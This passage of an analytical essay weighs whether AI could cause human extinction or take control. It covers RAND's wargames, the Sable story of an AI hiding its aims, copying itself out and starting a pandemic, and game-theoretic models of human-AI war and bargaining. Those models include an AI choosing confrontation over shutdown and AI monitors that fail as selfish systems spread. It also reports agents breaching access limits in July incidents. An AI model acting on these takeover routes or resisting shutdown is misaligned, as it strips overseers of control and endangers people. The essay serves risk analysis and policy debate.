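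Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer's article calls an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The full study is more cautious. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

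The team thought that people would find somewhere to live even if an AI made ordinary global warming worse. But deliberate mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. They accepted that this was a true extinction threat and might falsify their hypothesis, but they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity, and would fail without any one of them:

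- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had gone.

The last of these is a serious obstacle for now. A machine that started a pandemic would lose its own electricity supply if the pandemic killed most power-station workers.

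The team's claim that machines would need the objective of extinction is less convincing. They argue that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, which is probably true of the methods they studied. But the indifferent machine that Yudkowsky and his colleagues fear would not need that objective. A machine economy that covered the world's farmland with solar panels could starve humanity without aiming to, though it would already have to be independent of human labour and too strong for people to stop.

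### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later, by any method and at any pace.

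The objection is right about the threshold. RAND's calculations show how hard it is to kill the last few thousand people, who would matter very little to the outcome of a war. But the example of Rotterdam makes conquest look easier than it was. The German army was already in the country, with troops and officials ready to run an occupation. A machine that threatened a city would have to convince the government that it could carry out the threat and then make millions of people obey. The Dutch also had allies who kept fighting and eventually freed them. If machines controlled the whole world, there would be no outside allies to do the same, but the machines would first have to subdue every country.

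An AI might avoid much of the fighting by hiring people with stolen money or by manipulating what they believe, as the Observatory also suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet and do billions of dollars in damage, according to Gulf News. Other experts told the newspaper that such a takeover is far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Even a successful attack on power grids and banks wouldn't be enough to defeat humanity, because it would leave governments and armies in place, and it might cut off the computers the attackers run on.

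An AI that took control could also make people work for it, so it would not need to be able to survive without human labour. A takeover is therefore feasible earlier than extinction. But people could still withhold their labour, which is one reason an AI able to fight might prefer to bargain.

### The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

People who warn of defeat by machines often find it hard to say how it would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considers the doomsday arguments science fiction that appeals to a childish style of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a detailed story in their book, but present it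 as one way events might go and predict only the ending.

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable, which does much of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Galvanic leaves it running overnight on hard mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants without its makers' control, and hides this from them. After its release, it smuggles a copy of itself onto computers nobody is watching. It obtains money, hires and manipulates people, and secretly causes a pandemic. The survivors give it more computing power to look for treatments, and more robots to replace the missing workers. When it no longer needs people, it makes itself far more intelligent, invents technology they can't match, and uses up the planet's resources.

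The scenario depends more on Sable's copies sharing a hidden aim for years than on the pandemic, its most lurid step, which another disaster might replace. The July incidents only partly support that assumption, because the agents coordinated in large numbers but did so to pass a test. The scenario also depends on there being no comparable system working on humanity's side. That is easier to believe after a sudden breakthrough than in a year when several companies release models of similar strength.

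The scenario also depends heavily on robots. Sable keeps people alive as workers until robots can replace them, which gets around the obstacle that RAND's team identified. This is clever, and companies do have a commercial incentive to build such robots. But the plan then takes years, during which somebody might notice it. A plan with twenty steps, each 90 per cent likely to work, succeeds only about one time in eight. Sable could retry a failed step unless the failure had exposed it.

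In the last step of the scenario, the machines gain technology far beyond human reach, which makes them unbeatable rather than just dangerous. This step depends on an intelligence explosion and on the assumption that enough intelligence brings almost unlimited power.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Davis attacked that assumption in his review of Bostrom. He said Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and that his case for a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends on this simplification. Davis pointed out that making a machine ten times faster only saves time, because the slower machine can do everything the faster one can if its owner is willing to wait. He also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over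 their surroundings, but Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligent machine might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, with far more intelligence but not correspondingly more power over its surroundings.

Davis is surely right that intelligence has many parts. AI systems can now prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, yet they can't design an evaluation that METR's staff want to use. In one of the scenarios he mocked, a machine seizes the resources of the galaxy to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove it in November 2026 without any such seizure. This shows that a system can be superhuman at something very difficult without gaining any power over people, but it doesn't settle much, because Bostrom had in mind a far more capable machine.

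His point about speed is weaker in a conflict, where the other side doesn't wait. A general who can think for a month between each of the enemy's decisions has an advantage, even if the enemy is capable of all the same thoughts. The evolutionary argument doesn't clearly favour either side. People a hundred thousand years ago had brains much like those of people today but very little power. People became powerful by accumulating knowledge, developing tools and cooperating in large numbers. An AI system starts with much of that knowledge and can exist in large numbers, but it would need to acquire the tools.

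In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans owe their power to technology, not to any recent improvement in their brains, and that AI, as another technology, makes people more powerful too. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with good tools at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They also expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. They think a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell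 short on METR's open-ended tasks.

One reply is that a misaligned system could pass every minor test in order to gain access to something important. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers need not rely on the system's good conduct, since they can monitor it and limit what it can reach. In the July incidents, OpenAI's limits did not hold, and the agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access. However, Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and locked them out, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

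Their expectation of slow adoption also looks less secure within the AI industry. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. Adoption may well be slower in hospitals and power stations, which matter more to the outcome of a war. But a fast-moving AI industry could still produce a very capable system before the rest of the world was prepared for it.

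Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program. A beginner can't say which moves will beat them but can be confident of losing, so the lack of a convincing scenario is no reason for optimism. The comparison is fair but limited, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A beginner will usually be fine against an opponent with only a king and a pawn, and humanity starts with the armies, the factories and the power stations. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many of these assets people connect to AI systems before they know whether they can trust those systems. Davis advised leaving power grids and nuclear weapons to conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand very well. This would help a great deal against a machine only modestly more capable than people, but less against one that could persuade the operators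 to do what it wanted.

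## Whether the two sides would fight or settle

A war between machines and people over the world's power stations and chip factories would destroy some of them. Each side could expect to do better by dividing the undamaged stock according to their chances of winning. The same is true of most wars between states, so it is puzzling that states fight. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching a deal that both prefer to war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks the same about people and AI systems. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides play their best strategies.

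### The bargaining model

Let the disputed resources add up to 1. People win a war with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of the resources whoever wins, so the winner gets 1 − d. People can then expect p(1 − d) from fighting and will refuse any deal that gives them less. The AIs can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), and they will refuse less than that. The most people can get from a deal is whatever remains once the AIs have their minimum, so both sides prefer a deal to war when

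p(1 − d) ≤ people's share ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Goldstein's prose gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the AIs' minimum. If each side is equally likely to win and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 of the original total from war, so any settlement that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off than fighting.

The range is always as wide as the share that war would destroy, so some deal exists however unequal the two sides are. If people had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, their weakness would get them a worse deal, between 0.08 and 0.28, but it wouldn't cause a war. But the model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree about their chances and can trust each other to keep to the deal. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would meet either condition.

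### Who would be bargaining

Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems of roughly human-level power, because people can switch off a much weaker system and a much stronger one would lose almost nothing by fighting. He thinks models of strategy aren't useful in the latter case. If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, a deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 1 per cent. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for existential risk relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try faces much more complicated trade-offs.

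Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide middle range. Even if that range of ability is wide, AI systems that kept improving at the pace METR measured in 2026 might cross it in less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

AI systems also have no government, and it is hard to see how they could wage a war without one. Goldstein replies that they might form one. They could begin by going on strike at companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them, and eventually pay for their own police and raise taxes. They could vote in online polls and punish cheats with cyberattacks. He also argues that they wouldn't need a government, since most wars today are civil wars, and guerrillas can fight without much central control.

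The steps towards an AI state are speculative, but the agents in OpenAI's July incident organised a joint attack with little more than a message board. The lack of a government may hinder AIs more in making peace than in waging war, because a loose crowd of them could do a lot of damage but couldn't sign a treaty or stop its members from breaking one. Humanity has a similar problem, since a deal between the AIs and the United States would not bind China.

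### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war would again destroy a fifth of the resources. Each expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the resources by fighting and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the total available, so no deal can satisfy both. If each side put its chances at 60 per cent, they would still be overconfident, but their demands would add up to 0.96 and they could settle. Bargaining fails once the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent. If war would destroy half of the resources, overconfidence would never prevent a deal, because even two sides certain of victory would each accept half.

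Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of military victory. Researchers have no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and familiar weapons may not work, since a virus that kills people can't harm software. Researchers also can't reliably read an AI's plans or predict its behaviour in new surroundings.

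He admits that this uncertainty alone doesn't produce disagreement, since two people who know nothing about a coin can still agree that it has an even chance of landing heads. He therefore adds that AIs may weigh evidence very differently from people, and that people are likely to be overconfident because they think of AIs as obedient tools. A leader who was certain of beating the machines would demand 0.8, and AIs that thought the odds were even would demand 0.4. Together, these demands again exceed what there is to share.

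Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. A weak side would claim to be strong if the claim alone could get it a better deal. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal research, explain that bargaining can prevent this only by attaching some risk of war to claims of strength. Suppose each side has private information that could shift the chances of winning by up to 25 percentage points, and their combined losses from war would equal a fifth of the value of what they are disputing. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, no negotiating procedure could then bring the probability of war below 10 per cent.

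An AI could try to prove its strength with a demonstration, but it might lose its advantage by doing so. If it showed that it could break into a power grid, it would also show engineers what to repair. Humans could more easily convince an AI of their strength, because AI systems have read a great deal about human armies and governments. Humans would therefore probably make the more dangerous mistakes in judging the other side's strength.

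### When one side is getting stronger

War can also break out between sides that agree exactly on the odds of winning. Suppose people have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but that chance will fall to 20 per cent when the next generation of AI arrives. The resources in dispute yield 1 in each period. A war permanently destroys a fifth of that yield, and the winner keeps the rest.

If there is one later period, people who fight now expect 0.56 in each of the two periods, or 1.12 in total. If they make a deal instead, the AIs can give them at most the whole yield today, which is 1. In the later period the AIs could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting, so they will insist on at least that, and people will get no more than 0.36. A deal can therefore give people up to 1.36, which is better than war. The comparison changes as the future gets longer:

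| Later periods | People's expected gain from war now | Most a deal can give people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 2.44 |

With three or more later periods, people do better by striking first. Yet both sides would do better than in a war if they made a deal that gave people 0.6 in every period. With four later periods, people would get 3 from the deal instead of the 2.8 they could expect from an immediate war, and the AIs would get 2 instead of 1.2. But the AIs can't commit themselves to the deal, because once they were stronger they could expect 0.64 a period from fighting and would no longer accept 0.4. If the AIs foresaw that people would reason this way, they might attack first.

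Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Goldstein also cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. He expects AI to produce larger and faster shifts. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but they sometimes gain particular abilities suddenly, and they may begin to improve themselves.

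People might start a preventive war against AI just by switching off a lot of computers. While AI systems are weak, this costs little and hurts nobody, and few people would call it a war. It becomes a war only if people wait until the machines can resist. People have a reason to wait, because the systems are very profitable in the meantime.

Some concessions make the problem worse because they shift power. In Goldstein's examples, AIs weaken their position in every later negotiation if they accept an off switch, and people weaken theirs if they grant AIs the right to improve themselves. Baliga and Sjöström call one version of this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In one of their numerical examples, with AIs as the challenger, the AIs hold a tenth of the resources. Their chance of winning a war is 50 per cent plus 4 points for every tenth they hold,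 and each side loses 0.1 by going to war.

The AIs can then expect 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44 from war, far more than the tenth they have, so people must give them more to keep the peace. But each concession also makes the AIs stronger, and they stop preferring war only when they hold two thirds. People expect 0.36 from fighting at once, so they will give up no more than 0.64, which is just short of two thirds, and the result is war. Baliga and Sjöström note that the sides may avoid this if they can keep short-term promises and make the concessions in small instalments. That could work for computing power, but it is harder to see how people could hand over an off switch in instalments, since it either works or doesn't.

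Powell (2006) found that much the same mechanism underlies preventive wars, disputes over concessions of this kind, and attacks by a side that fears the other will strike first. For instance, if whoever attacked first had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each side could expect 0.56 of what was at stake from a surprise attack, so no division could give both that much.

### Keeping a war limited

Even after a war has begun, the two sides usually have a common interest in keeping it small. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so both limited war and total war are stable. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks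 the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies build this confidence on focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect. For example, an army may stop at a river or a coast, or refrain from using gas because its opponent has. Such lines work best when they mean the same thing to both sides, as when a government spares enemy cities in the hope of protecting its own.

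Goldstein thinks many of these lines would be missing from a war with AIs. The AIs may have no civilians, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the safety of their own. The AIs may also have no territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. They might not see nuclear weapons as a special category. Without some symmetry, neither side can easily match the other's restraint, and a small war may grow into a total one.

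This is a better explanation of why a war might escalate than of why it would begin. Goldstein also understates how physical AIs are. They run in data centres, which occupy fixed sites, and an agreement to spare those sites in return for sparing hospitals and water supplies would be easy to understand. It would be harder to keep, because the AIs would be running their side of the war from the data centres.

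### Trust, pre-emption and confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves bargaining out and asks when an AI would rather seize control than continue to work under human supervision. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period while it runs, and in each period there is a probability s that people shut it down for good. It can remove this threat by confronting them, which costs it C once and the reward for that period. As in the model by Turner and colleagues, a discount rate γ sets how much it values later rewards. The two choices are worth:

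Cooperation: 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

Confrontation: γ/(1 − γ) − C

A very patient AI, with γ = 0.99, that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period values cooperation at 50.25 and confrontation at 99 minus the reward it loses by fighting. It will therefore fight if it would lose less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. An AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk would accept a loss of only about 3.7, and a very short-sighted AI would not fight at all.

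Saklakov then models this as a game in which people choose whether to trust the AI or pre-empt it by shutting it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, people who know this won't trust it, and there is no stable peace. If it would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can be stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Saklakov adds that people might still attack a harmless AI if they suspected it was dangerous.

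The logic is sound, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient AI would need a better than even chance of success, even if trying cost it nothing. The second is that people have nothing to offer. If they could reduce the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent in each period, the highest cost that the patient AI would accept to fight would fall from nearly 49 to about 8, and with no risk at all it would do better by cooperating. A settlement is therefore possible even in Saklakov's model, if the AI believes people's promise to reduce the risk.

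Fear can prevent a settlement even when almost everyone wants one. Baliga and Sjöström describe a situation in which attacking first brings an advantage and a few players would attack no matter what, but nobody can tell who they are. The most nervous of the peaceful players attack in case the other side does. This gives slightly calmer players a reason to attack too, and so on. Under some conditions war becomes certain, even though committed aggressors are very rare and everyone would prefer peace to a fight in which both sides attack. People dealing with AIs whose goals they can't check would be in much the same position.

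### Measuring AI and capping its growth

To reduce disagreement, Goldstein recommends tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games that involve AI, and more research into how AI systems work internally. Better measurement would be useful, but even METR's measurements are still very imprecise, and Saklakov warns that working out whether a complex AI would gain by fighting may take an impossible amount of computation. Better measurement also wouldn't solve the problem of power shifts, since both sides in the worked example already knew the odds. It could even make a preventive war more likely if the weakening side learned how little time it had left.

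Limits on the growth of AI address power shifts directly, but limiting the speed of growth only delays the danger of war without removing it. Suppose people's chance of winning a war falls from 70 to 20 per cent, by ten points in each of the five periods after the first. A deal can then give people up to 4.4 over the six periods, against 3.36 from war now. If the whole fall came right after the first period, a deal could give them only 2.8, so they would do better to fight. Slower growth keeps the peace here because people remain strong for longer. But if AIs then stayed dominant for more than ten further periods, people would again gain by striking first.

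A limit on the final level of AI power would do more to prevent war. If people's chances of winning never fell below 45 per cent, a deal could give them at least as much as an immediate war, however long the future lasted. This result assumes that the damage from a war is permanent. By contrast, in Baliga and Sjöström's model the damage occurs only once while the winner's gains last for ever, so sufficiently patient sides will fight over even a small shift in power. Any limit would also have to bind every developer, and each would gain by exceeding it while the others complied.

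Goldstein's other suggestions conflict with each other. To create focal points, he would make AIs more like people and perhaps give them a territory, such as Antarctica. He suggests publishing lists that match each human city with a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose if they attacked. But he also wants to make it harder for AIs to act together, by building them in many different ways and making each loyal to an existing country. An AI state in Antarctica would make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it would also give the AIs the government they now lack.

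### Contracts and property for AIs

In the most developed proposal for peace, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because the present law pushes people and AIs towards violence. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Today an AI belongs to the company that made it. If it shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, but if only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

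Salib and Goldstein don't think threats of punishment would help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. They also reject a simple right not to be shut down, the promise that would calm Saklakov's AI. They argue that people couldn't credibly promise to respect such a right as AIs became more capable, and that it would only transfer value from one side to the other without creating any.

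Trade creates value. People might supply computing power that an AI wants, and the AI might supply a cure for a cancer. The law could enforce many small bargains like this, but not a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. If trade raised the value of peace in the example from 3 to 6 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking would still be the best response to an expected attack, so peace would be possible only if each side thought the other was more likely than not to hold back.

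Trade can also avert a preventive war. In the earlier example with four later periods, a deal gave people at most 2.44, and war gave them 2.8. If peaceful trade added just over 7 per cent to the yield in every period, and people received the gain, striking first would no longer leave them better off. If the gains ended as soon as AIs became stronger, trade would have to add more than 36 per cent to the yield in the first period to prevent war. The proposal therefore works best if people still have something to sell once AIs are stronger. Salib and Goldstein think that people could have something to sell for longer than most expect.

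The danger is that AIs would use their wealth to become stronger, as the challenger does in Ethelred's trap. Salib and Goldstein reply that if the rights made any difference, the expected effect would be to reduce the risk. They add that AIs with property would have something to lose, so courts could punish them for fraud or violence. They also note that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are powerful and whose interests don't always match the public's.

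The comparison with corporations is only partly reassuring. A corporation acts through people whom the police can arrest, whereas an AI might move its money and its own code beyond a court's reach. An AI also couldn't fully rely on human promises, because a parliament that grants property rights can repeal them. Small, repeated bargains reduce this risk, since each side can stop trading if the other cheats, but they don't protect what an AI has already saved.

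### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems, thinks compromise is more likely than war even with AIs that don't share human goals. An AI with the goal of acquiring paperclips could try to take over the world, or it could earn money legally and buy them. War is wasteful and might fail, and Barnett thinks trade would usually be the better choice even for an AI that could win. If humans were very weak, they would be easy to defeat, but they would also pose little threat, so the AI would gain less by defeating them.

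He also doubts that there would be only two sides. Power among people, companies and states is uneven, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of it, and he expects the same of AIs. They would differ in training and compete with each other. Even copies of a single model might want different things, since each could care about its own interests. Most AIs would then benefit from a legal system that protected their property from other AIs, and people could keep their property under the same system.

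A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* supports this view by saying that many social scientists hold that war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for parties that are rational, well informed and able to negotiate successfully. Barnett sees no good reason to expect that AIs and people would fail to meet these conditions, but Goldstein disputes this.

Barnett's critics reply that the waste of war may be tiny compared with what the winner would gain. An AI that hoped to use the energy of whole stars might accept fifty years of repairing the damage on Earth. They also argue that weak humans could still be a threat, because they could build another AI with different goals. A legal system protects the weak only as long as those with the power to seize property choose not to.

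In the critics' most serious argument, the AI is the side that expects to lose its advantage. With help from AI, people might soon learn how to give machines the goals they want. An AI with unwanted goals might therefore expect its makers to replace it with a more obedient model, which would give it a reason to strike while it could, just as people have in Goldstein's version. Barnett answers that this argument treats AIs with unwanted goals as a single group that would act together against everyone else, which he thinks unlikely.

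But he accepts that an orderly transfer of power over just a few years would be hard to arrange. If AIs came to own more than 95 per cent of all capital but had no say in government, governments would be tempted to tax or seize their wealth, and the AIs would have reason to act first. Barnett considers this a real problem and a much better argument for expecting a violent takeover than the usual ones. He wants institutions that can adapt before anyone has a reason to overthrow them, possibly by granting AIs legal rights.

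## Losing control without a war

A settlement that both sides keep can still leave people worse off than they were before they built AI. A deal has to give each side at least what it would get if the talks failed, and for people that could be much less than they have now. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection prefers paying to having his windows smashed, but he would be better off if the gang had never come. People could also lose influence without any bargaining, if markets and governments no longer depended on them.

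### When markets and states stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no machine ever plotted against anyone. People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests that both may serve people more because they depend on human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output has gone to paying for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies pay people because they need their labour, and then make what people want because people have the money.

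Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same would happen with a government that drew its taxes from AI companies and used machines as police. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it after they were gone.

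This can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human review of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back will fear its rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants distort their users' judgement but the teams still win, important work will drift away from human values before any AI system acts alone.

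In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

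The history supports the claim that being needed has protected people, but it doesn't rule out other protections. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and don't serve in armies. But pensioners vote, and younger workers expect to become pensioners themselves. No country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work matters.

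### Whether everyone would lose power

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), finds the argument clever but unconvincing. He points out that an individual already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against him, yet societies rarely unite to exploit a law-abiding person. He sees no reason to expect AIs to collude against humans either, least of all across the border between China and America, and thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely. This is a good objection to the idea that machines will conspire, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, just as rising rents can drive poor tenants out of a city without any collusion among landlords.

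*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum, predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people's hands, not that all humans will lose it. If wages disappear and AIs own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have strong reason to stop before they lost control themselves, and they would know when to stop if their AI advisers were truthful. A gradual process would also leave time to respond.

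*Also very rough response*, a comment on the notes, says the argument doesn't need AI to be misaligned in the ordinary sense of not doing what its developer wants. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares the usual reassurances to a shell game. People who hear that workers will lose economic power answer that the state will redistribute income. When told that the state will have less reason to do so, they answer that democratic culture will force it to. Each answer is reasonable alone but relies on another institution that has also stopped needing people. Redistribution may even make matters worse, because citizens who live on state payments need the government, which no longer has to rely on them.

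A small group keeping power is probably more likely than everybody losing it. For most people, the difference between these outcomes would depend on how that group chose to treat them.

### Mohseni's model of a peaceful bargain

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when a peaceful bargain leaves people better off than they were before AI existed. Goldstein's bargaining model compares peace with war, whereas Mohseni's compares peace with the past. People and AI divide one unit of resources, and the result depends mainly on these quantities:

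- *independence*, the fraction of its normal productivity that the AI would keep without human help, from 0 (it can do nothing alone) to 1 (it doesn't need people at all);
- *capability*, how much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources;
- *alignment*, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to people's welfare, with the rest of the weight going to its own goal;
- *bargaining power*, which covers advantages such as patience and speed;
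- *the cost of conflict*, what each side would lose if bargaining failed.

If people hold a share x of the resources, their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, people need only a fifth of the resources for the same welfare, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

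Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people at all and has an independence of 0.7. Working alone with all the resources, it would achieve 70 per cent of its full output. If it gave people a quarter of the resources in return for their help, it would work at full productivity with the rest and achieve 75 per cent. Both sides gain, since people need only a fifth. An AI with an independence of 0.9 would give up at most a tenth, which leaves people with a welfare of 0.39. In general, exchange alone can keep people above their old level only while

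share people need < 1 − independence

In this example, independence has to stay below 0.8. The calculation assumes that a fifth of the resources is also enough to sustain human labour and the infrastructure behind it. The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because greater capability increases the gains from working with people and from working alone in the same proportion.

The condition shows that a good deal exists, but it doesn't guarantee that people will get it. Suppose conflict would leave people with half their former welfare, or 0.32, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. It will offer them barely more than 0.32, which takes less than 8 per cent of the resources. People will accept, because refusing would be no better, and will live in peace with half their former welfare. This can happen even when the AI is completely dependent on people, if their share of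 the resources is enough to keep them working.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. Suppose they need a fifth of the resources to survive, and the AI is fully independent and doesn't care about them. To secure that share, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's full output. That gets harder as the AI improves. If people can destroy three units of output, they threaten 30 per cent of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, but only 3 per cent if its capability is 100.

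When the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its alignment protects them. With a capability of 10, giving people a fifth of the resources costs the AI 2 units of its own goal and provides them with 0.63 units of welfare. The AI will be willing only if it values a unit of their welfare more than three times as much as a unit of its goal. The minimum alignment is

(capability × 0.2) / (capability × 0.2 + 0.63)

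The requirement is about 0.76 for a capability of 10. For a capability of 100 it is about 0.97, which means the AI must value people's welfare about 32 times as much as the goal. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to about 0.84 and 0.98. Nobody could measure a real system against these numbers, because they depend on the units used for welfare and goals in the model. Mohseni claims that, for any fixed choice of units, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows.

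The alignment also has to last. Mohseni supposes that different versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A version that leaves people a fifth of its resources will lose out to a selfish one unless the selfish version loses at least that much to penalties on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 60 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 30 per cent and the generous version survives. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, detection gets worse as selfishness spreads. Once selfish AIs make up more than a third of the population in this example, they take over.

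### Comparative advantage

Many economists would answer that people can still sell their work even if AI is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith explains why in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI works as the engineer and the human as the doctor, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI worked as the doctor instead, it would produce only $1,000. Economists call this comparative advantage. As long as computing power is scarce, it will be worth paying the human.

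Smith says only that this could happen, on the condition that AI faces some limit that doesn't also apply to people. If AI's owners can turn energy into more computing power without limit, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save them once their owners had better uses for the land and labour that horses required. Smith thinks chip production has enough bottlenecks of its own to make such a price rise unlikely, and he favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

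Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows how people could earn high wages while losing their leverage. In his model, AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power. People still earn wages because employing them frees computing power for other uses, but nobody will pay them more than the cost of replacing them with computers. Average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If a human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the top of Restrepo's range, all human brains together perform about 10^28. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second.

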